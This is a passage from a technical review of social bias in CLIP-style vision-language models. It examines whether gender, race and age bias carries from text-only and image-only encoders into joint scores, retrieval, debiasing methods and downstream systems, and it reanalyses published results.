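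A rough calculation shows that a common cause could produce a correlation between text-only and cross-modal scores close to the 0.70 in Janghorbani and de Melo's data. Girrbach and colleagues' counts of who appears with each word have correlations of 0.75 to 0.84 with CLIP's cross-modal gender bias. If these counts had a correlation of 0.80 with both the cross-modal and the text-only scores, the two scores would have a correlation of 0.64 without either influencing the other. Girrbach and colleagues measured bias only between images and text, so how well the counts predict text-only or image-only scores is unknown.

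Janghorbani and de Melo also tested ALBEF, a model trained on different and much smaller caption datasets, by measuring how much more often it matched each group's photographs with positive words than with negative ones. Over the fifteen pairs in their table, ALBEF's scores have a correlation of 0.78 with CLIP's cross-modal scores, compared with 0.70 for CLIP's own text encoder. ALBEF has an advantage because its test uses the same photographs as CLIP's cross-modal test, but no part of ALBEF is used to compute CLIP's scores. A correlation of this size can therefore arise from shared stimuli and a shared culture alone.

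If training data are the common cause, changing only the data should change the bias. In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) compared CLIP models trained on OpenAI's 400 million pairs with OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-400M, using the same two architectures and the same loss. They had each model label photographs from FairFace and from PATA, a set of 4,934 pictures of people in everyday scenes, and counted how often it chose a crime-related label for each group. Their skew is the relative gap between two groups' rates, so 0.5 means one group receives the label 50 percent more often. For race, they averaged the skew over all pairs of groups.

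| Photographs | Architecture | Gender skew, OpenAI data | Gender skew, LAION | Race skew, OpenAI data | Race skew, LAION |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | ViT-B/32 | 1.19 | 0.45 | 1.81 | 1.64 |
| FairFace | ViT-L/14 | 0.23 | 2.18 | 5.28 | 2.76 |
| PATA | ViT-B/32 | 1.09 | 1.86 | 3.59 | 0.69 |
| PATA | ViT-L/14 | 0.20 | 3.10 | 1.54 | 2.18 |

Switching to LAION raised the gender skew in three of the four comparisons and lowered the race skew in three of the four. The abstract reports the opposite, that LAION improves gender fairness and increases racial skew, so the detailed results are the better guide. The differences are large in both directions. On PATA, the larger model trained on LAION gave one gender the crime label about four times as often as the other, compared with 1.2 times for the model trained on OpenAI's data. But some of these ratios rest on few cases, since the models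 chose a crime label for only 3 to 13 percent of the photographs.

The effect of the architecture also depends on the training data. Moving from the small model to the large one cut the gender skew by about 80 percent with OpenAI's data, but raised it with LAION on both sets of photographs. Ghate and colleagues may have found no overall effect of architecture or model size because opposite effects cancel when averaged.

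Hamidieh and colleagues examined CLIP's training data and suggested that uneven representation of groups may be a root cause of its biases. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (2024), a study of 43 CLIP models, found that the more widely people share a bias, the more strongly the models reflect it. Some judgements about traits that can't be seen, such as trustworthiness, appeared only in the models trained on the largest dataset. The 131-model study found that dataset size had a weak effect, so more data may not raise the average bias much, but it may add kinds of bias that models don't learn from smaller datasets.

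None of these studies measured how a change in training data affects the unimodal and cross-modal scores of the same models. Al Sahili and colleagues' comparison would suit this well, because text-only and image-only tests could be run on the same checkpoints. If switching to LAION moved all the scores for a stereotype in the same direction, they would probably have a common cause. If only the cross-modal score moved, the unimodal tests would be poor predictors of it, even when the source of the bias is known.

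When a model's training data are public, statistically controlling for the counts can partly separate carry-over from the effect of the data. In the earlier example, the counts have a correlation of 0.80 with each score. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.70 with each other, holding the counts constant reduces it to 0.17, so most of the agreement would come from the data. The remaining 0.17 would still not prove carry-over, because simple counts miss indirect associations, where a word picks up a gender from other words that often appear with it. Such associations could affect both encoders and produce the same correlation as one encoder influencing the other.

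## Changing one encoder and watching the joint scores

Changing only one encoder of a trained model avoids the problem of shared training data, because the data are the same before and after the change. Any difference in the joint score must then come from that change.

Changing one encoder can provide evidence of carry-over only if the change reduced the association in that encoder, which a text-only or image-only test before and after can check. The model also has to keep its other abilities, since a model that can no longer recognize doctors will show no bias about them either. Researchers usually report joint scores and accuracy, but seldom text-only or image-only scores from before and after the change.

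### Removing a direction from the text vectors

The simplest change is to delete a social direction from the text vectors. The researcher takes the difference between the vectors for "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman" and scales it to length one to get a direction $u$. The matrix $P = I - uu^\top$ then removes the part of any vector that lies along $u$, so a text vector $t$ becomes $Pt = t-(u\cdot t)\,u$. This is an orthogonal projection, which is different from the linear projection at the end of each encoder.

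$P$ is symmetric, and applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. For any image vector $v$, therefore,

$$v\cdot Pt = v^\top P\,P\,t = (Pv)\cdot(Pt)$$

Removing the direction $u$ from the text embeddings alone gives the same dot product as removing it from the image embeddings alone or from both. If $u$ is the first coordinate, for example, the first term of the dot product disappears when either vector has a zero there.

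Cosines differ slightly because the edited vectors have to be scaled back to length one. In an image search, rescaling the query vector multiplies every photo's score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. Editing the photos as well divides each score by that photo's remaining length. A photo with a component of 0.2 along $u$ keeps a length of 0.98, so a score of 0.250 rises to 0.255. Changes of this size can reorder photos with nearly equal scores but will not remove a large bias.

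A similar identity holds for every linear edit. Multiplying the text vectors by any matrix $M$ has the same effect on the joint scores as multiplying the image vectors by $M^\top$, because $v\cdot Mt=(M^\top v)\cdot t$. A successful edit of this kind therefore shows that the direction matters to the joint score, but not which encoder the bias came from.

Whether the edit succeeds depends on the photographs. With $g_I$ for the difference between the two groups' average image vectors, as in the four-product derivation, the gap between the groups' scores for a query becomes

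$$g_I\cdot Pt = g_I\cdot t-(g_I\cdot u)(u\cdot t)$$

The edit removes only the part of the gap contributed by the direction $u$. If the remaining part has the opposite sign, the bias can grow. In the earlier reversal example, $g_I$ was (0.2, 0, 0.1) and the text vector was (0.05, 0.1, −0.2), so the gap was −0.01. Deleting the first coordinate removes a contribution of 0.01 and leaves a gap of −0.02, which doubles the size of the bias.

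The researcher can also take the direction from the photographs. If $u$ is $g_I$ scaled to length one, the formula gives a gap of zero for every query, even though the edit changes only the text embeddings. Search results could still be skewed, because rankings depend on the highest-scoring photos, not on averages.

Berg and colleagues used labelled photographs in this way to change only the text side, but with a learned edit instead of a projection. They froze both encoders and placed two trainable tokens in front of each query. They trained a small classifier to predict a person's gender from the photo's scores with ten queries such as "a photo of a smart person", and adjusted the tokens to make its predictions worse. Gender MaxSkew on FairFace fell from 0.233 to 0.073, but text-to-image retrieval became 25 percent worse. When they added CLIP's contrastive loss on ordinary captioned photos,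 MaxSkew was 0.113 and retrieval improved by 3 percent.

Tokens trained only on gender also cut the race MaxSkew by 40 percent, but this was in the version without the contrastive loss, so some of the drop may come from damage to the model. The main result, which is more reliable, is that changing only the queries halved the gender bias without harming retrieval. However, the tokens were trained to reduce bias using photographs, so this result does not show that the bias originated in the text encoder.

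### One-sided and two-sided edits compared

*Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* compares three ways of removing bias, including Biased-prompts (Chuang et al., 2023) and CLIP-clip (Wang et al., 2021). Biased-prompts computes a projection matrix from phrases that name social groups and applies it to the text vectors. It needs no training or photographs. CLIP-clip uses labelled photographs to find the coordinates of the image vectors that reveal most about gender, then deletes those coordinates from both the image and text vectors.

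Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli's method adds one small module after both encoders to estimate the biased part of each vector, then subtracts that part. One training loss makes the biased parts of an image's vector and its caption's vector similar. Another makes the cleaned vectors for prompts such as "a male dancer" and "a female dancer" match images in the same way.

The scores below are for the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, with the last two methods trained on FairFace. MaxSkew measures bias, so lower is fairer, and accuracy is for labelling ImageNet photos.

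| | Original | Biased-prompts (text only) | CLIP-clip | Joint method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, FairFace | 0.218 | 0.161 | 0.103 | 0.080 |
| Gender, UTKFace | 0.114 | 0.179 | 0.083 | 0.040 |
| Gender, FACET | 0.478 | 0.460 | 0.478 | 0.446 |
| Age, FairFace | 0.657 | 0.777 | 0.647 | 0.608 |
| Age, UTKFace | 0.421 | 0.578 | 0.402 | 0.377 |
| Age, FACET | 0.744 | 0.635 | 0.742 | 0.738 |
| Accuracy after gender edit | 68.31% | 65.07% | 68.00% | 68.05% |
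| Accuracy after age edit | 68.31% | 66.43% | 67.97% | 68.34% |

The text-only edit lowered the gender score on FairFace, equivalent to the over-represented gender's share falling from about 62 to 59 percent, but raised it on UTKFace. For age, it gave worse scores on both sets of face portraits but the best score of all on FACET's everyday photographs. The edit to the text vectors is the same for every set of photographs, so the difference must come from how the groups' image vectors differ in each set. The formula predicts this when a direction found in phrases only partly matches the one that separates the groups' photos.

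The pattern appears in more than one model. Across four sizes of CLIP, two attributes and three photo sets, the text-only edit raised MaxSkew in 9 of 24 comparisons, five of them on UTKFace. The joint method raised it in two, by no more than 0.003. But the text-only edit was the best of the three methods for age on ViT-L/14, on all three photo sets, so an auditor can't assume that a result for one backbone will hold for another.

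Comparing CLIP-clip with Biased-prompts does not isolate the effect of editing one side or both. CLIP-clip deletes the same coordinates from the image and text embeddings, but deleting them from the images alone would have given the same dot products. The more important difference is that CLIP-clip uses labelled photographs to identify bias, while Biased-prompts uses phrases. Berg and colleagues' tokens, which were also trained on labelled photographs but changed only the text side, brought the same model to 0.113 on FairFace, close to CLIP-clip's 0.103.

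CLIP-clip and the joint method also had the advantage of training on faces from the dataset used to test them. When Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli trained them on UTKFace instead, their gender scores on FairFace were 0.133 and 0.101. Both are better than the text-only edit's 0.161, so the advantage of using photographs does not depend on training and testing on the same dataset.

The text-only edit also reduced accuracy the most on this model, by 3.2 percentage points for gender. Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli argue that editing only one modality puts images and texts out of alignment. For a plain orthogonal projection this can't be right, apart from the effect of rescaling, because editing both sides gives the same dot products as editing one. Biased-prompts adjusts its matrix further, so this argument applies to it only approximately. But in their own results for the gender edit on ViT-B/32, CLIP-clip,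 which edits both sides, lost 3.8 points of accuracy, while Biased-prompts, which edits only text, lost 3.0. A simpler explanation is that the deleted directions also help to distinguish objects.

There is better evidence that matching the two encoders' biases helps to remove them. Without the loss that matches them, the joint method's gender score on FairFace rose only from 0.080 to 0.095, but its race score rose from 0.353 to 0.492, compared with 0.528 for the original model. Its age score rose from 0.608 to 0.691, worse than the original model's 0.657.

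A medical model gives a further comparison. Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu (2026), in *FairEnc*, fine-tuned CLIP to detect glaucoma from retinal images and clinical notes. On the text side, they pulled together the vectors of notes that a language model had rewritten with different demographic details. On the image side, they penalised information about race, gender, ethnicity and language. Their main fairness measure is the gap between groups in the share of people the model flags as having glaucoma, averaged here over the four attributes:

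| Version | Average gap between groups (points) | Diagnostic performance (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP baseline | 7.1 | 68.4 |
| Text-side debiasing | 9.9 | 70.7 |
| Image-side debiasing | 7.8 | 72.9 |
| Both | 5.1 | 74.0 |

Neither one-sided version improved on the baseline for fairness, but the combination did. The evidence is weak. Each figure averages three training runs, and the standard deviation of the gap ranges from 1.2 to 5.5 points across the debiased versions. Elhabebe and colleagues also chose the strength of each loss for the combined version, which puts the one-sided versions at a disadvantage. Both encoders kept learning from the image-note pairs in every version, so neither encoder stayed fixed.

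### Fine-tuning one encoder with the other frozen

In *Freeze and Reveal*, Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the text encoder, the image encoder or both in the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, while freezing the rest of the model. They reasoned that the encoder whose fine-tuning reduces the bias more must be the more biased one.

Kavuri and colleagues took their training data from CelebA-Dialog, a set of captioned celebrity portraits, and inferred each person's gender from words such as "he" or "she" in the caption. They used ratings of fringe, glasses, beard, smile and age to label each portrait as stereotypical or anti-stereotypical for that gender, then fine-tuned on the anti-stereotypical ones. They call this counterfactual data augmentation, although it selects real portraits without altering them.

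The test for bias was VisoGender, a benchmark of photographs of people at work. The model has to match the person in a given occupation with the right gender. Some photos show one person with an object, and harder ones show two people. The gender gap is the difference between the model's accuracy on men and on women.

| Fine-tuned part of CLIP | One person: accuracy | One person: gap | Two people: accuracy | Two people: gap |
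|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Text encoder | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Image encoder | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.07 |

The published accuracies for the unmodified model on photos of two people are 0.41 for men and 0.65 for women, which differ by 0.24. However, the published gap is 0.30 and the published average is 0.56. Both would fit if 0.65 were a misprint for 0.71.

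Kavuri and colleagues conclude that CLIP's image encoder is more biased than its text encoder and that this holds across methods, but their other two methods give less support. One fine-tunes on a third of the training portraits, selected by how stereotypical they are. Fine-tuning the text encoder this way raised the gap on photos of two people to 0.37, while fine-tuning the image encoder left it almost unchanged at 0.29. The other method fine-tunes on stereotypical portraits and subtracts the resulting change from the model's weights. This lowered accuracy on photos of one person to between 0.17 and 0.46. On photos of two people, the gap was 0.08 when the method was applied to the text encoder and 0.33 when it was applied to the image encoder. The 0.08 gap is small because the model failed for both men and women, with an accuracy of only 0.06.

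Even the clearer results don't show where the bias comes from. The joint score depends on the product of an image difference and a text vector, so changing either one can reduce it. If an image encoder learned to compensate for a stereotype in the text vector for "doctor", the bias would appear to come from the image encoder. The training data also favour the image encoder, because portraits captioned with the person's gender teach it to recognise gender from faces, whereas CLIP's text encoder can already distinguish "he" from "she". Almost all the improvement in the table comes from recognising men more accurately, which fits this explanation.

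Kavuri and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for PaliGemma 2, a Google model that combines an image encoder with a language model and answers in text, so it is not a dual encoder. Fine-tuning its language part cut the gap for one person from 0.33 to 0.01 and raised accuracy from 0.63 to 0.99. Fine-tuning its image part cut the gap to 0.03, but accuracy fell to 0.40. They suggest the results differ because the language part has 2.5 billion parameters and the image part has 0.5 billion. If so, the design partly measures which part can learn more from fine-tuning rather than which part holds more bias.

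With little extra work, an auditor could run the image-only and text-only association tests before and after fine-tuning to see whether the encoder's own association changed. They could also fine-tune on an equal number of randomly chosen portraits to see how much of the gain comes from practice at recognising gender.

### Switching off attention heads in the image encoder

A more precise intervention changes a small part of one encoder without retraining. Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, studied a ViT-L/14 model trained on LAION-2B, a public set of about two billion image-caption pairs. Its image encoder has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each. An attention head gathers information from different parts of the picture and adds it to a running total. The image vector in the joint space is the sum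 of the projected contributions, so a single head's contribution can be compared directly with text vectors.

They ran the model on 25,416 FACET photographs of people in 42 occupations and proceeded in three steps:

1. For each head and occupation, average the head's contributions over the photographs and compare the result with text vectors for the occupation and for demographic groups, such as "woman" or "older person".
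2. Flag the heads that align much more with one demographic group than with the others, provided that they also align with the occupation to some degree.
3. Replace each flagged head's contribution with its average over all photographs, so that it no longer varies from one person to another, and label the photographs again.

This last step, called mean ablation, leaves the text encoder and the photographs unchanged. Yasser and colleagues measured bias with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1 and here shows how strongly the predicted labels differ between demographic groups in the same occupation.

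| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.30% | 0.381 (gender) |
| Four flagged for gender | 64.72% | 0.362 (gender) |
| Four random ones from the same layers | 64.16% | 0.381 (gender) |
| None | 64.30% | 0.224 (age) |
| Three flagged for age | 64.50% | 0.222 (age) |
| Three random ones from the same layers | 63.87% | 0.226 (age) |

The four gender heads account for about 5 percent of the average gender bias. The random control, which averages ten draws, shows that this is not a general effect of removing heads. However, the random heads were not selected for their effect on V, whereas Yasser and colleagues set the two thresholds for flagging gender heads by trying 2,400 combinations and keeping the one with the lowest V at no loss of accuracy. They acknowledge the risk of circularity. Selection alone probably can't explain the result, because the random draws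 varied by only 0.002. If V varied that much among 2,400 random sets of four heads, removing the best set would lower it by about 0.007, compared with the observed 0.019. Choosing the thresholds on half of the photographs and measuring V on the other half would test this directly.

The effect is much larger for some occupations. Among photographs of doctors, 180 of men and 179 of women, the model gave these labels:

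| Heads switched off | Men labelled "doctor" | Men labelled "nurse" | Women labelled "doctor" | Women labelled "nurse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 39.4% | 13.4% | 78.2% |
| One head in the last layer | 38.3% | 37.8% | 26.3% | 60.9% |
| All four | 38.3% | 36.7% | 29.6% | 55.3% |

A single head produces most of the change. It also accounts for about 90 percent of the reduction among photographs of craftspeople, where the model had labelled 38.6 percent of the women as sellers but 14.2 percent of the men. A method that describes heads in words matched this head to phrases such as "a photo of a woman". Switching off all four heads made the model 7.6 points more accurate on doctors but 5.4 points less accurate on nurses, because it labelled more nurses as doctors. Yasser and colleagues therefore treat ablation as a diagnostic tool, not a way to remove bias.

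Switching off the three heads flagged for age had almost no effect on age bias. Among photographs of guards, the model recognised 89.3 percent of young people but only 44.8 percent of the 29 older ones, and switching off the three heads raised V slightly, from 0.238 to 0.247. Age information may be spread over many heads, or the method may be poor at finding it. One of the three was also the last-layer head that matters most for gender, and switching off all three lowered the average gender V by 0.015, nearly as much as switching off the four gender heads did.

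This is good causal evidence that gender information in the image encoder affects the joint scores, because only the image vectors changed and the predictions moved in the expected direction. But it doesn't show that the image encoder alone is responsible. The head likely adds something close to "woman" to the image vector, which raises the score for "nurse" because the text encoder places "nurse" near "woman", so the bias depends on both encoders. Yasser and colleagues also chose the heads by comparing them with text vectors, so the experiment doesn't show whether a head that produces a high image-only association score would have the same effect.

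### Replacing the text encoder or changing its language

The multilingual models that Al Sahili and colleagues audited have new text encoders. If a model's image encoder is identical to that of its English-only counterpart, any difference in the joint scores comes from the text side. The skews below are relative gaps between groups, measured with English prompts and FairFace photographs. "Warmth" compares traits such as trustworthy and friendly with their opposites.

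| Multilingual model | English-only model | Gender and crime | Race and crime | Race and warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-CLIP | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.23 to 0.87 | 5.28 to 0.40 | 0.25 to 2.24 |
| NLLB-CLIP | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 1.19 to 0.07 | 1.81 to 2.58 | 0.22 to 4.49 |
| CAPIVARA-CLIP | OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.45 to 1.00 | 1.64 to 0.44 | 0.37 to 2.74 |

The values for the multilingual models come from the detailed results, because the summary table seems to list several of them under the wrong headings. These values contradict the abstract's claim that every multilingual model has a stronger gender bias than its English-only counterpart, since NLLB-CLIP's gender-crime skew is far lower than that of the CLIP model with the same architecture. The only consistent increase in the table is for race and warmth, where all three new text encoders produced much larger gaps.

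The published definition of skew does not fit these numbers either. It compares average cosines, so a skew of 4.49 would mean one group's average cosine was more than five times another's, which is implausible for CLIP. The numbers more likely come from comparing how often each group receives a label, as in the same researchers' study of training data.

The comparison also doesn't always hold the image encoder fixed. NLLB-CLIP comes closest. Its developer froze the ViT-B/32 image encoder and fine-tuned a translation model's encoder on about 106,000 captioned images, with the captions translated into 201 languages. Al Sahili and colleagues describe M-CLIP as keeping the ViT-B/32 image encoder, but their results list it as ViT-L/14. CAPIVARA-CLIP started from an OpenCLIP model that already had a multilingual text encoder, so its image encoder may differ from the one in the OpenCLIP baseline.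 Only the NLLB-CLIP row is a reasonable test of changing the text encoder, and there the three skews moved in different directions.

Changing the language of the prompts gives a cleaner comparison, because the weights of both encoders and the image vectors stay the same. In NLLB-CLIP, the race-crime skew on FairFace was 0.13 in Spanish, 0.49 in Xhosa, 2.58 in English, 8.39 in Turkish and 17.27 in Finnish. The text vectors must cause this variation, but not necessarily through stereotypes, because a poor translation of "criminal" could change the skew as much as a stereotype could. A language model translated the prompts, and Al Sahili and colleagues checked only a few of them by translating them back. The most extreme ratios also probably come from groups that almost never received the label.

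Al Sahili and colleagues also argue that NLLB-CLIP's shared encoder carries English gender stereotypes into languages without grammatical gender. They cite an average gender-crime skew of 3.11 in Turkish, Farsi and Finnish, but their detailed results list skews of 0.11, 0.59 and 0.26 for these languages on FairFace, and at most 0.48 on their other set of photographs, so the argument lacks support. Testing it would require a text-only association score in each language. If the languages with the strongest text-only stereotypes also had the largest skews, with the image vectors unchanged, that would be direct evidence that bias carries over from the text encoder.

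### Locked image encoders as a test of inheritance

None of these interventions tests the claim that a dual-encoder model inherits bias from a network trained earlier on images or text alone. LiT is well suited to testing it, because the associations in its pretrained, locked image encoder cannot change while the text encoder trains. If researchers train text encoders on the same captions against several locked image encoders, any consistent difference in joint bias must come from the image encoders.

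Zhai and colleagues built a set of models to measure accuracy that would also suit a test of bias. They locked five image encoders with the same ViT-B/16 architecture and trained a text encoder for each on the same 15 million image-caption pairs. DINO and MoCo-v3 had learned from ImageNet pictures without labels. The other three had each learned from a different set of labelled pictures: ImageNet, a larger version of ImageNet, and Places, a collection of scenes. The models based on DINO and MoCo-v3 reached almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 55.5 and 55.4 percent, so a difference in bias between them would be hard to attribute to quality.

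On the image-only career test in the vision transformer study, MoCo scored much higher than DINO. If image-only bias carries into the joint space, the MoCo-based model should place photographs of men closer to the word "career", relative to photographs of women, than the DINO-based model does. If the captions determine the joint bias, the two models should score about the same. Two models could differ by chance, so a better experiment would use all five image encoders and train several text encoders for each, starting from different random weights.

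Zhai and colleagues also compared different ways of starting and training the image encoder, using 4 billion image-caption pairs:

| Image encoder | ImageNet accuracy | What a bias test could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained and locked | 70.1% | How far a fixed image-only bias reaches the joint score |
| Pretrained and allowed to change | 57.2% | How much of the pretrained bias survives training on captions |
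| Trained from random weights | 50.6% | How much bias the captions produce without any inheritance |

The middle row would provide the before-and-after measurement needed to support the inheritance claim. Zhai and colleagues also varied the text encoder, starting the language models BERT and T5 from either random weights or weights pretrained on text. Comparing the two starting points for the same network, with the same locked image encoder and captions, would test whether a language model's stereotypes survive training on the captions.

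Some of the multilingual models already have this structure. NLLB-CLIP's text encoder was a translation model before it was trained to match a frozen image encoder, and CAPIVARA-CLIP's developers used LiT's training objective. But Al Sahili and colleagues measured only the joint scores of these models, so their results cannot show whether bias in the original language network predicts bias in the combined model.

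Zhai and colleagues describe the linear projection on each encoder in LiT as optional. If the image-side projection is trainable, the image-only score in the joint space can change even though the image encoder is locked, so a researcher running the LiT experiment has to apply the image-only test to vectors from both before and after the projection.

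## Whether joint-space bias reaches retrieval results and applications

Bias in CLIP's vectors affects people through the products that developers build on them. Some, such as image search, use the image-text cosine similarities unchanged. Others, such as captioning systems, involve further training on new data, and some image generators keep only one of the two encoders.

### Search results built from the same cosines

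In their propagation study, Ghate and colleagues tested the simplest case, search without further training. They used two sizes of CLIP, ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, and BLIP-2, a Salesforce model that joins a frozen image encoder to a language model. The social groups were Asian, Black and white men and women.

In one experiment, they took 1,000 face images of Black women and gave each image a single-category score, its association with 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words. They then used each image as a search query over 20,000 words in short sentences, and averaged the human pleasantness ratings of the 500 closest results. The outcome is the Spearman correlation, which compares rank orders, between the two figures over the 1,000 images. The other seven experiments follow the same plan:

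| Search query | Association score compares it with | Measured in the top 500 results | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face photo | pleasant and unpleasant words | average rating of the words | 0.81 |
| Phrase naming a group | pleasant and unpleasant pictures | average rating of the pictures | 0.78 |
| Emotional picture | phrases for one group and for all groups | share of phrases naming that group | 0.91 |
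| Emotional word | photos of one group and of all groups | share of photos showing that group | 0.78 |
| Emotional picture (baseline) | pleasant and unpleasant words | average rating of the words | 0.84 |
| Emotional word (baseline) | pleasant and unpleasant pictures | average rating of the pictures | 0.87 |
| Face photo (baseline) | phrases for one group and for all groups | share of phrases naming that group | 0.94 |
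| Phrase naming a group (baseline) | photos of one group and of all groups | share of photos showing that group | 0.76 |

Each experiment with social groups gives 18 correlations, one for each group and model, and the two experiments without groups give three each. The 114 correlations have a mean of 0.83 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Of these, 42 come from baseline tests of, for example, whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words. The other 72 concern bias and average about 0.82.

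Ghate and colleagues call their association score intrinsic, but it is cross-modal in every row, so the study tests only whether bias carries from the joint space to search results.

A high correlation is also partly a result of computing both measures from the same cosines. The invented example below has four photos and four words, with each word's pleasantness rating in brackets. Each photo's association is its cosine with "joyful" minus its cosine with "murder", and the search returns only the closest word.

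| | "joyful" (0.95) | "calm" (0.80) | "damp" (0.35) | "murder" (0.05) | Association | Rating of closest word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo 1 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.95 |
| Photo 2 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Photo 3 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Photo 4 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.25 | −0.06 | 0.05 |

The rank correlation between the last two columns is 0.8. Some correlation is expected, because the association uses two of the cosines in each row and the search picks the largest of all four. Photo 2 is an exception because its closest word is on neither attribute list.

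The real experiments share stimuli in the same way, since the 50 attribute words are also among the 20,000 words the search can return. When the search returns emotional pictures, it returns 500 of only 900, so the average rating covers far more results than someone using an image search would look at.

Ghate and colleagues reply that the link is not trivial because its strength differs between groups. When BLIP-2 retrieved emotional pictures using phrases for a group, the correlation was 0.86 for white women, 0.53 for Black men and 0.51 for Asian men. They suggest that BLIP-2 represents Black and Asian men poorly because texts mention them less often. But in the baseline, where BLIP-2 retrieved face photos, the correlation was 0.53 for white women and 0.86 for Black women. The frequency of a group's name can't easily explain why the correlation for white women is high in one experiment and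 low in the other. The variation shows that the two measures are not identical, but it doesn't show that they are independent.

Each correlation also compares members of only one group. A high value for Black women means that images of Black women with lower association scores retrieved less pleasant words than those with higher scores. The correlation would not change if CLIP lowered the score of every image of a Black woman by the same amount. For phrases, the comparison is between combinations such as "Korean uncle" and "Korean king".

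Bias between groups appears instead in the group averages. Black women had the lowest average association with pleasantness (−1.43), followed by Black men (−1.31), and Asian women had the highest (1.21). Ghate and colleagues standardised these figures, so they show the order of the groups but not how far apart they are. A more direct test of propagation would check whether ranking the groups by the average rating of their search results gives the same order.

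They also conclude that larger models propagate more bias. For photos of white women and pleasant words, the correlation was 0.78 in ViT-B/32 and 0.88 in ViT-L/14. But the correlation also rose from 0.80 to as much as 0.88 in the pleasantness baselines, which involve no social groups. The larger model may simply rank words and pictures by pleasantness more like people do, which would make its search results easier to predict without widening the gaps between groups.

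A much larger comparison, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026), tested 194 CLIP-type models without further training. One task was to tell blond from non-blond hair in celebrity photos, where few of the blond people are men. Each model's score was its accuracy on the group it handled worst, usually blond men. Larger models scored better overall, with a rank correlation of 0.48 between size and score. But in 26 comparisons between models that differed only in size, the larger one did worse 16 times. Size alone therefore doesn't reliably help or harm the worst-off group, and the overall correlation probably reflects differences in training data and other design choices.

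### After further training

In *From Global to Local*, Ryan Ramos, Yusuke Hirota and colleagues started with 29 CLIP models and selected ten with similar accuracy but different levels of bias. They connected each one to the same language model, Phi-3, by training a small connector on the same data while keeping both models frozen.

One study measured bias in each CLIP model by MaxSkew and by gaps between groups in retrieval accuracy. In the systems built on these models, it measured gaps in the quality of captions and answers, and how strongly the output depended on a person's gender or skin tone. None of the 28 correlations between bias in the CLIP models and bias in the finished systems was significant. The largest, 0.61 with a p-value of 0.06, was between ethnicity bias in CLIP and skin-tone bias in the finished system.

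With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 0.05 level. If the true correlation were 0.5, a test would reach significance only about 30 percent of the time, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate link for any one pair of measures. But if all 28 true correlations were 0.5, about eight tests should have been significant, and none were. The tests are not independent, since they share the same ten models, but this result still makes a general link of that size unlikely.

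Ramos and colleagues attribute the result to the convergence described earlier, which they say happens because every connector has to suit the same frozen language model. To test this, they computed the cosine similarity between every pair of pictures in each model, then compared models by taking the cosine similarity between their lists of values. The average similarity between models rose from 0.940 before training to 0.994 after.

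This measure can overstate convergence. If the cosines in each of two models averaged 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the two lists of cosines would have a cosine of 0.997 with each other even if they were unrelated. A correlation, which subtracts each list's average, would show how much the models agree.

The comparison could also miss a link between CLIP's bias scores and bias in the finished systems, because those systems use only CLIP's image encoder, while both scores also depend on the text encoder. An image-only test would be a more suitable predictor, and it could be run on the same ten models.

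An earlier experiment changed the bias in pretraining instead of only measuring it. *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models* (Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues, 2023) studied LXMERT, ALBEF and BLIP, which combine images and text inside the network. Each model got an extra round of pretraining in which gender-neutral captions gradually replaced the originals, so that "A woman walking her dog" became "A person walking their dog".

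They measured bias by hiding the gendered words in captions and checking whether the model's guesses exaggerated the data's links between gender and objects. A score of zero means that the guesses reproduce those links. The extra round of training moved the score of one version of LXMERT from −0.036 to −0.001. After fine-tuning on questions about pictures, the effect was inconsistent. On one set of questions, the gender-neutral ALBEF exaggerated gender links less than the original ALBEF, while the gender-neutral BLIP exaggerated them more than the original BLIP.

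Cabello and colleagues conclude that a model's bias before fine-tuning is independent of its bias afterward. They ran most of the experiments only once, so some of the inconsistency in their results may be noise. An extra round of pretraining on gender-neutral data narrowed the accuracy gaps between gender groups on several tasks in most models, a benefit their bias score did not capture.

There is a similar contrast in language models. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports that earlier work found little transfer of bias through fine-tuning, but that bias does transfer when developers adapt a model only by writing prompts. Using CLIP without further training resembles prompting in this respect.

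Pretraining bias still affects fine-tuned image models when the fine-tuning data are scarce or biased, according to an earlier finding by Angelina Wang and Olga Russakovsky that Ramos and colleagues cite. The null results from larger training runs may therefore not apply to a company that adapts CLIP with a few hundred of its own photos.

### Text encoders inside image generators

In Stable Diffusion, a text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, and another network, the denoiser, uses them to turn random noise into a picture step by step. Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes its text encoder from CLIP, so the encoder's bias can reach users even though the model does not use image-text cosines to generate the picture.

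*LightFair* (2025) introduces a method for reducing this bias and measures how the bias affects generated pictures. For each of 80 occupations, it compares the vector of a neutral prompt with the average vectors of generated pictures of men and women in that job. It also generates 500 pictures per occupation from the neutral prompt. The more the prompt's vector favoured one gender, the more unequal the gender split in those pictures was.

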